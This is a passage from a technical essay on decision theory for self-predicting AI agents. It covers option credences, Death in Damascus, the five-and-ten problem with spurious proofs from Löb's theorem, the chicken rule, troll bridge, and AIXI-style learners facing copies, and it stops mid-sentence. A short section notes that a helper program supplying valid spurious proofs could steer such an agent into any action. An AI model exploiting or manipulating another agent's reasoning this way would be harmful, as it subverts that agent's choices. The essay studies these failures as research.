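The decision theorist James Joyce holds that deliberation requires option credences, which are degrees of belief about which option one will choose. Liu and Price (2019) explain his reasoning in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to go to a concert. To see going as up to her, she must believe that deciding to go would cause her to go, so she needs beliefs about what she will decide. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling. As the concert comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to go, and that confidence is itself evidence that she will. While she deliberates, she may therefore ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as having skipped nine of the last ten concerts. Joyce calls this freedom evidential autonomy.

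Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, answers many of the arguments against having credences about one's own choices, and warns that doing without them would damage the foundations of probability theory. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign a probability to the man's choice when he couldn't, since he usually knows more about himself than they do.

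Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps in our credences are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, then found new evidence and is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and she hasn't reached a new figure yet. The example makes the gap less alarming, but it doesn't explain why deliberation should cause one, since a person can start deliberating without new evidence.

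Their explanation is that we normally answer questions about our own present attitudes by looking outward. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather, not her state of mind. They make the same point about choices with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the question about today by deciding, and the owner can charge him for the toast. He answers the question about tomorrow with a forecast, which commits him to nothing. When his forecasts keep failing, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. To the guest, the second question only repeats the first.

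Vavova, who criticizes Hájek, describes the view he attacks more broadly than he does. Hájek treats it as a claim about having credences concerning what you will do. Vavova says its supporters think it is irrational to use evidence about what you are likely to do while you are deciding what to do. Ana might have a reasonable credence that she will stay at home and still be wrong to let it influence her decision. So even if Hájek shows that having such credences is harmless, it doesn't follow that she may reason from them.

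Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey defined credences by the gambles a person would choose, and this definition doesn't allow a credence about the choice itself. But if Ana carries a phone that predicts her behavior, and we count her and the phone as one agent, that agent has credences about which option Ana will choose. Similarly, they argue that what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision is what Ramsey would call a partly formed intention, and that both agree a person doesn't reach it by studying evidence about herself.

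They seem right that Joyce and Levi disagree less than it appears. But in a machine, the predicting phone could be a real component, and the designer would have to decide whether the component that makes choices may read its output. That decision affects how the machine will behave, whatever we call the number the phone produces.

### What option credences could be for

An agent most clearly needs to predict its own choices when its plans depend on what it will do later. Ismael observes that her decision to raise her hand almost guarantees it will go up, while a decision about how much to exercise this month is less reliable, because her will may fail. Suppose a gym membership would be worth $100 to Ana after its cost if she went regularly, and would lose her $60 if she didn't. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will go regularly, joining is worth 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $60 = −$12,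 and she shouldn't join. If she treated all her future visits as under her present control, she would join and probably lose $60.

Rabinowicz reports that Levi allows an agent to predict its own later choices in the same way as it predicts other people's. Levi objects only when the agent assigns probabilities to the options it is choosing among now.

Rabinowicz suggests two uses for credences about present options as well. One is to save effort by spending less time thinking about options that look unattractive and that the agent is unlikely to take. This is sensible when time is short, but it could keep the agent repeating its habits, because it would continue to neglect whatever it had rarely done before.

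The other use is in cases where the best act depends on how likely the agent is to do it. The standard example is Death in Damascus, published by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be, and we can suppose that its predictions are right 99% of the time. The man survives only if he and Death are in different cities.

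A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed but unknown. If q is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is waiting there is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). His chances of survival then look like this:

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

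Whichever city the man leans toward, the other looks safer. Rabinowicz uses this feedback between the man's inclinations and his credences about which city he will choose to explain why he can't settle on a choice. The only stable point is a 50% credence in choosing each city, where the two look equally good. Even then he should expect to die wherever he goes, since Death is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent doesn't waver in this way, because it gives itself a 1% chance of surviving in either city and so is indifferent between them.

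In the pauper's case, the more confident he is that he will buy the armor, the better buying looks. A causal agent could therefore make either choice, depending on its initial credence. In Death in Damascus, the opposite feedback returns the agent to an intermediate credence from any starting point.

Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He is right that an act's probability doesn't appear in the formula for its expected value. But in the Death in Damascus problem, the act's probability determines the probability that Death is in Aleppo, which does appear in the formula. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives a simpler counterexample. If Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what he or anyone else expects, his prediction of his own behavior gives him a reason to act differently.

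Levi would say that cases like these are not genuine decisions. His example is Newcomb's problem, where he argues that the probabilities commit the agent to credences about its own choice. Rabinowicz's equations for combining conditional probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever choice it makes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, and that, whichever prediction she made, there is a 99% chance that its choice will match. The only credence in taking one box that fits both beliefs is 50%. If an agent isn't allowed to have such a credence, it isn't allowed to hold both beliefs either. But a robot may still face a predictor, such as someone running a copy of its program, and it has to do something whether or not its engineer calls the situation a decision.

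### Leaving the present choice open

For most purposes, a planning program can intervene on its present action and forecast its later choices, including the ones it would regret. Ismael recommends something similar for people, which is to treat the decision as a free variable and then work out what to expect given each possible decision, allowing for the chance that they won't carry it out.

This design avoids the mistake of McDermott's robot, which stayed next to a bomb because it had predicted that it would save itself. No forecast of the present choice can replace the choice, because the decision routine never reads one. If other robots need to know which way this one is about to turn, a separate component can tell them. The routine should have access to that component's forecast only when something in the world responds to it or to the same facts about the robot, as Death does. It then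 also needs a rule for when to stop deliberating, or it may go back and forth between two cities until it is too late to leave. (Agents that prove things about their own programs face a separate difficulty, which involves Löb's theorem.)

Joyce and Hájek would object to leaving the present choice without a probability, and so would the designers of universal learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory also gives every act a probability. Rabinowicz thinks the theory could do without these probabilities, since it only needs the probabilities of outcomes given each act. In game theory, Robert Aumann's model assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for everyone's actions, including their own.

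Other critics would object to forecasting later choices. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn considered extending the ban on option credences to future acts, and that the philosopher Frederic Schick applied the weak thesis to options an agent expects to have later. The economist Peter Hammond's theory treats a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice of a complete plan, so Ana could choose "join the gym and go every week" today as one option worth $100. Levi rejects the equivalence because her later visits aren't yet hers to choose. Ana could make the complete plan available by arranging now that she can't skip a visit, but until she does, she should value the membership at −$12.

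## Agents that reason about their own source code

An engineer gave the corridor robot its travel times, but a more general program has to work out the effects of its actions itself. If the program is part of the world it reasons about, it can use its own source code as one of the facts. In some designs, this lets it construct a valid proof that a good option is bad, where the conclusion is true only because the program acts on it.

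The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about how much money it gets can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10.

### Choosing by proof

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, describes the kind of agent that can get this wrong. A program called world() calls another program, agent(), while calculating a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the action for which it has proved the highest U.

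In Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. The agent can prove from the code of world() that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box. If the predictor used a different program that provably gives the same answers, the agent could discover that too. The main attraction of the design is that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are.

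Since the agent takes one box, any statement that begins "if it takes both" starts from a false premise. Slepnev explains why this is harmless. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes. Anything follows from a falsehood, so it could also prove that taking both yields a trillion dollars. It would then take both, contradicting what it had proved. If its axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof, so both options stay open while it is choosing. This gives a deterministic program a usable sense of "could", much like the labels in Yudkowsky's planning program.

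The argument works because an unfounded promise of a high payoff leads the agent to take the action, and the promise is refuted when the payoff doesn't come. An unfounded warning of a low payoff is never contradicted, because the agent avoids the action.

### The spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant show how such a warning can arise in the five-and-ten problem. Their agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. The search succeeds if it runs for long enough, even though one would expect it to fail.

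The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ standing for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the implication is true for every statement.

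Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search will find a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" has a false condition and is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what the agent's code does, so the agent's own proof system can establish this.
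6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof, and takes the $5. Further thought won't help the agent, because P is true and the proof is valid. Since the agent's search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which exists.

The problem arises in step 4, which uses the same rule of logic that made every "if" statement about the corridor robot's right turn true. Once the code determines that the agent takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true. Only the second matches what the $10 bill is worth, but both are equally true in logic.

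A commenter on Slepnev's essay gave an example that doesn't involve proofs. An agent gets 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Checking the adviser's record for falsehoods would therefore not protect the agent.

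Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, later worked out a complete example with proofs in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.) The agent in the example receives a proof from a helper program and acts on it only if it is valid. The helper looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on these agents, commented that such a helper could get an agent to do anything.

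### Why comparing options matters

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traced the problem to comparing options. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will yield at least $7 avoids the problem. It relies on only one "if" statement, whose condition is true because the agent then takes the action it describes. But the agent needs a suitable threshold, because at $4 it might take the $5 bill.

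Most useful agents compare actions. Fallenstein considers an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent may prove that doing so yields $1 and take the $5 instead. The proof's conclusion is then vacuously true, because the agent never takes the $10.

People can have equally absurd beliefs about options they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows he will take the $10 and thinks he would have to be blind to take the $5. His belief is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better one.

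### Being unsure of oneself

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem can arise even when an agent is uncertain what it will do. No real machine can be certain, because its hardware can fail even if it knows its code perfectly. But they say an agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%.

Uncertainty removes the division by zero that occurs when an agent conditions on an action it is sure not to take, but the resulting probabilities may be useless. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do many other harmful things, so going right looks disastrous, and the agent keeps going left for that reason alone. The agent treats its action as evidence about the action's causes, as the corridor robot would if it trusted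 its log.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair is to have the agent act against any proof about what it won't do. Slepnev and Nesov's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If it is provable that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
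2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race toward each other. Suppose the agent could prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It can also prove, by reading the world's code, that taking the $10 yields $10. Together these would prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the first step would then make it take the $10. It would get $10, so the claim that taking the $10 yields $0 would be false. A sound proof system proves nothing false, so the agent can't find a proof of that claim. The rule prevents such proofs without ever being triggered.

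In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, a commenter asked why an agent choosing between $5 and $10 should consider anything else once it has read its own code and seen that it takes the $10. Nesov replied that the agent also needs a response in case it finds that it takes the $5. If it responds to that finding by taking the $10, it makes the finding impossible.

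Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that the rule seems to make the agent sabotage its self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether an agent free to edit its code would keep the rule. Garrabrant points out that the rule also assumes the agent knows everything that follows from what it has proved. A real theorem prover might fail to prove "I take the $5" but prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and complete the loop that way.

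### Searching in a fixed order

Trying short proofs first does not always protect an agent from spurious proofs. An agent that does this and accepts any proof about the payoffs solves the basic five-and-ten problem, because proving that the $10 bill yields $10 takes only a few lines. But as cousin_it pointed out, the world program might do a long calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof only needs to show that the agent never takes the $10, so the spurious proof can be shorter.

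For a simple class of agents, Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when the order in which an agent considers possible payoffs matters. For each action, the agent goes down a list of payoffs, asks an oracle whether the action provably leads to each one, and stores the first for which the answer is yes. If it is provable that the agent won't take the action, the answer is yes for every payoff, so the agent stores the first one on the list.

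Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would lead it to store 5 and 0, and so not to take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the agent won't take the $10, and it takes the $5. If both lists instead start with 10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of the $10 bill, such a proof would lead it to take the $10, contradicting what was proved, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies.

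Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent which doesn't know the payoffs beforehand can guarantee the best choice only if every list begins with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any action that the agent provably won't take immediately appears to yield that top value, so the agent would choose it. Other orders work in some cases, but only by luck. The theorem covers only agents with an oracle in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action, but it suggests that the chicken rule is less arbitrary than it looks.

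### Exploring at random

An agent can also learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally taking each of them at random. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

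Exploration can be harmful, since some actions, such as switching oneself off, are irreversible. It also teaches an agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished because it was a fluke, but an agent programmed to steal would never be hired.

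Copies raise the same difficulty. Suppose two copies normally cooperate in the game with the million-dollar prizes, and each explores independently. When one defects at random, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so both learn to defect and end up with $1,000 each. Garrabrant therefore says that a private source of randomness gives the agent a *causal* counterfactual. A causal theorist would consider that a success, but Slepnev and his colleagues wanted agents that take their copies into account.

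### Pointing at a modified copy

The agent can avoid spurious proofs if it never supposes anything false about its own code. We can arrange this by writing the world as a program that takes an agent as its input. To evaluate the $10 bill, the agent constructs a copy of itself that takes the $10 in this situation and otherwise behaves as before. It then gives that copy to the world program as input and works out the payoff. Because the copy really does take the $10, the agent doesn't reason from a false condition, and the spurious proof by Löb's theorem doesn't arise.

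This implements do(a) in code, and it seems to be the right fix for the five-and-ten problem. It also works for a series of choices, because the modified copy can reason about the later choices in the same way.

The difficulty is deciding what the pointer should change. In Newcomb's problem, if both the prediction and the choice use whichever agent the world program receives, the modified copy changes both and the agent takes one box. If the predictor has its own listing of the original agent's source code, the modified copy changes only the choice and the agent takes both boxes. Whoever writes the world program therefore has to decide whether the agent influences the prediction.

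An agent that evaluates each action by considering a copy of itself modified to always take that action can also go wrong when its partner can read code. Suppose the partner cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. Each copy's action is fixed, so the partner defects against all of them, and the agent concludes that it should defect. We could require partners to treat a fixed action like one the agent chooses, but an agent can't count on meeting only such partners.

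A commenter asked Slepnev what proof search adds to the simpler method of replacing every call to the agent with a constant. He replied, "Admittedly, not much", except that his agent would notice another program that provably returns the same value as it does. Benson-Tilsen gives essentially the same reason for studying proof search. So the five-and-ten problem comes with having an agent recognize its copies by logic alone, and a designer who already knows where the copies are can avoid it by using the simpler method.

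### The troll bridge

The chicken rule and exploration create another problem for agents that do reason this way. *Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat about an agent that can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the first version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

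The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff. Its proof system can establish the following:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for an action it takes, so its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.

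So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent wades through the stream.

Weighing the risks doesn't make the agent cross, although its refusal may look like reasonable caution because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. In a second version, the agent assigns probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. This exception is a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if an explosion had a payoff of −0.000001. With that payoff, crossing would still be worth about 0.1 on average at a 99% risk of explosion.

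Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that gradually learns probabilities for mathematical statements may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops. An ordinary learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sensible, because if crossing would show that its logic is broken, and broken logic makes the troll appear, it should not cross. Someone replied in the discussion that a chess player who dismisses a move because only a mad player would make it has not worked out what the move does. The move may look mad only because she always avoids it.

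The reply seems right. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the step is evidence about the agent's logic. But the agent is choosing whether to step, and stepping won't break its logic. If it treated its action as an intervention, it would stay as confident in its logic as before and cross. So the result is a serious problem for agents that add "I cross" to their beliefs and see what follows, but much less of one for causal agents.

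According to *Troll Bridge*, agents of this kind need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule also makes the troll's trap possible. The discussion doesn't suggest that such situations are common. The example is a test for theories of counterfactuals, and may be too hard for any of them to pass.

### Logical counterfactuals

A general solution would be a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a logical or mathematical fact were different. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need such a theory. They try to build one using causal graphs and another using proof search. Functional decision theory also needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges.

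The usual philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help here, because it counts every counterfactual with an impossible condition as true. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably couldn't have been fish. On the usual account, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that they would behave exactly as they do. Likewise, if an agent can prove which bill it takes, every payoff it could assign to taking the other bill is equally correct.

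Some researchers hoped to separate serious counterfactuals from silly ones by the length of their proofs. A statement about the $10 bill would be silly if the shortest way to prove it were to prove first that the agent doesn't take the $10. Slepnev objected that changing the formal system can make some proofs longer and others shorter. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses the original form of the troll bridge, a world that pays 10 for one action if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and pays 5 for any other action.

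*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) argues that an agent's expectations about what an action would lead to should equal its expectations conditional on taking the action. Otherwise, someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on. Demski still considers the troll bridge a real problem for this view, because conditioning keeps the agent off the bridge.

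A more recent paper in logic, *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025), defines rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions. The rules track whether each assumption is factual or counterfactual, and they explain what counterfactuals mean without using possible worlds or other models. This advances the logic of counterfactuals, but an agent making a choice would also need rules that prevent it from citing its own rejection of an option as a reason to reject that option.

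Demski and Garrabrant also consider the possibility that there are no correct logical counterfactuals to find. When we say that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the $10, we are comparing, from outside the problem, what different agents would get in its place. We have already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, and the agent can't observe that division from inside. Demski and Garrabrant reply that even if agents invent their counterfactuals, intelligent agents are doing something when they choose well, and nobody has explained what it is.

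A designer can accept that there may be no fact about what would follow if a program returned something it provably doesn't return, and still judge ways of filling in the answer by their results, as engineers judge other approximations. Some ways lead the agent to take the $10 bill, and others lead it to take the $5 bill. It is still hard to find a single method that also gives good results when copies, predictors and trolls respond to the agent's reasoning as well as to its action.

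## Learning agents that predict their own actions

Unlike an agent that searches for proofs, which is given the source code of its world, a learning agent has to infer how its world works from experience. That experience includes its own actions, so its designer has to decide whether it should predict them too. Researchers have studied this decision most precisely for idealized learners with unlimited computing power, beginning with AIXI.

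### AIXI takes its actions as given

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its preference for simple environments takes the form of a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) for each computable environment ν, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI predicts percepts by averaging over all the environments:

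ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

When a formula contains a double bar, everything to the right of the bar is an input. For a deterministic environment, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the future percepts as U(q, a₁…aₘ), the output of a universal computer U that runs the environment's program q on the agent's actions. AIXI calculates the expected reward of every possible plan and takes the first action of the best one.

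The AIXI formula assigns no probabilities to the agent's own actions. After each step, AIXI reweights the environments by how well they predicted the percept, and the action itself doesn't change the weights. This prevents the self-delusion of the model that picked a box at random and became certain that the box held the prize. But it also means AIXI has no beliefs about itself, so it can't use its own behavior to predict a similar agent.

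### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter give the name joint AIXI to their variant that explains its actions and its percepts with the same hypotheses. Its mixture covers the whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, as a single sequence, and each action changes the weights before the agent predicts the next percept:

w(ν | history, a) = w(ν) × ν(history, a) / ξ(history, a)

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the joint mixture can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept repeats the action the agent has just taken. For at least one endless sequence of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to 0. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, learns this rule whatever the agent does, because the rule is one of its hypotheses.

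In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and no program could produce the sequence the adversary needs. Joint AIXI might never take those actions, so nobody knows whether it would learn badly when it chooses its own.

The failure also depends on how the mixture handles programs that stop, or run forever without producing the next item. Because of these programs, the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1 at each step, the joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

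The paper also briefly describes another mixture, which keeps the hypotheses about both actions and percepts but reweights them only by the percepts, so it treats each action as an intervention. Up to a constant factor, this mixture assigns every run of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's does. It therefore can't fail in the copying environment, because the probability of the whole run stays above some positive number, which is possible only if the probability of each next percept approaches 1. This looks like the most promising of the three mixtures for a designer who wants a self-model without self-delusion, although it ignores any evidence from the agent's actions.

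### Why the agent's choices fall outside its hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary because they had no useful guarantee about how joint AIXI acts. For every hypothesis in the mixture, a program can approximate the probabilities from below by repeatedly raising its estimates, but it cannot determine when they are final. To pick the better of two actions, the agent has to compare two values approximated this way, and the lower estimate may later rise above the higher one. Its choices are therefore harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so no hypothesis in the mixture describes the agent correctly.

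Adding the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses doesn't help. The new hypothesis changes the mixture, which may lead the agent to choose a different policy, and that policy may also be missing from the list.

In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the true hypothesis positive probability. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, usually fast. We can measure its error by the number of extra bits it would need to record events using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. If its prior for the true hypothesis is 1/1024, the expected total of these extra bits over all time is at most log₂ 1024 = 10.

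One way to get a grain of truth is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one-half and then, like the agent Rebel, does the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by choosing its answer with a fair coin flip. The program therefore prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the oracle may give either answer.

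An agent that plans with a reflective oracle is a program with access to that oracle, so its hypotheses can include the agent itself. No ordinary program can replace the oracle. For some reflective oracles, however, a program can repeatedly guess the oracle's answers, and its guesses eventually stop changing, though nobody can tell when they have stopped.

### Self-AIXI

In an earlier paper, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described an agent called Self-AIXI, which keeps its self-model separate from its world model. The world model is a mixture over environments that learns only from percepts, and the self-model is a mixture over policies that learns only from the agent's actions. Self-AIXI ranks its present actions by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, much as Ana valued a gym membership by predicting how often she would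 go.

The agent learns nothing about its environment from its own actions, so it reasons causally about its present choice. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, and suggests that people plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

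Repeatedly looking one step ahead can produce long-range planning. Once the self-model learns that the agent improves on its forecast by one step, the forecast includes that improvement, and the agent's next choice improves on the new forecast. Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Their proof assumed that the agent's own policy was among its hypotheses, a condition that reflective oracles can meet. It also assumed that the self-model's plans are not much further from optimal after an unexpected action than after an expected one.

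*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the second assumption can fail. For a suitable choice of the programming language that defines simplicity, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to plan optimally, even with a grain of truth. An agent could get stuck, for example, if a plan pays off only at the third step and the agent's self-model predicts that it will give up after the first. The agent would then never start the plan, so it would get no evidence against the prediction.

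Random exploration fixes this. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that if Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random and has a grain of truth, its reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. They also describe an agent that has no model of its environment and predicts only how much reward it will get after each action. That reward depends on what the agent does later, so it also needs a correct hypothesis about itself.

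### A single model of self and world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, combines the self-model and environment model that Self-AIXI keeps separate. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including what the agent does and how everything else responds. From a weighted mixture of these hypotheses, the agent derives both the probability of its next action (its self-model) and the probability of the next percept given that action (its environment model). It updates the weights after every action and every percept, so it can learn about its environment from its own actions and about itself from its percepts.

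This matters only if the prior links the two. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link within a universe by

S = log [ w(policy and environment together) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

If S is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with two separate models. A prior based on simplicity provably always contains some links, because programs that share parts are shorter to describe together. In the main example, part of the environment is another agent running the same program.

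The argument that simplicity favors copies holds when comparing individual pairs of programs, but simplicity alone doesn't make it likely that a given partner is a copy. Two different 20-bit programs take about 40 bits to describe, while two copies of one program take little more than 20, so a particular identical pair gets about a million times the weight of a particular mismatched pair. But there are also about a million times as many mismatched pairs, which roughly cancels that advantage.

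### A partner that may be a copy

Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, and each cares only about the current round. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the agent's probability that its partner is an exact copy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent also thinks that any player's moves, including its own, are like fair coin flips, and that a partner who isn't a copy flips separately. If the agent cooperates, the probability that its partner does too is c + (1 − c)/2. The same holds for defecting, so

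Cooperate: 2 × (1 + c)/2 = 1 + c

Defect: 1 × (1 + c)/2 + 3 × (1 − c)/2 = 2 − c

The agent should cooperate if c is above ½. If it treats its move as an intervention, the partner cooperates with probability ½ whatever the agent does, and defecting is better by 2 to 1.

Now suppose that c starts at 10% and that the partner really is a copy with the same beliefs. Both defect in the first round. A copy was certain to match the agent's move, and a separate coin flip had a 50% chance of matching it, so the odds in favor of a copy double with every round:

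| Round | Chance that the partner is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

From the fifth round on, both cooperate and earn 2 instead of 1. An agent that treated its moves as interventions could also become sure it faced a copy, but it would keep defecting and earning 1.

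Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the outcome depends on what share of independent players the agent thinks would defect forever against a defector. Suppose it believes that a quarter would and that the rest flip coins. Shared defection is then weaker evidence of a copy, and c never rises above 31%, however many rounds are played. The two copies defect forever, although both update their beliefs correctly. With this prior, they would have needed to start with c above 20% to end up cooperating.

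In either case the agents reach what the paper calls an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs approximately predict what it observes. The paper's convergence theorem guarantees that agents that have a grain of truth and plan without a fixed limit will reach such an equilibrium, but not that they will cooperate.

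An agent with no self-model can also learn to cooperate here. If an agent like AIXI gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves, it will pass the same threshold and earn the same rewards. But it will believe that its cooperation causes its partner to cooperate, which is false when both move at the same time.

### When the agent's own move misleads it

If the partner is a simple program that always defects, the agent with the 10% prior also sees four matching moves. It cooperates in the fifth round and gets 0 points instead of 1. The mismatch shows that the partner isn't an exact copy, so the agent goes back to defecting.

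A worse mistake leads the agent to avoid the action that would expose it, like the agent that kept left because only a cosmic ray would have sent it right. Suppose an agent has gone left every day and earned 1 each time. It gives 99% to an ordinary universe, where going right would pay 10 but the agent goes right only one day in 10,000. It gives the other 1% to a universe in which it goes right today and gets nothing. Its probability for the ordinary universe if it goes right is

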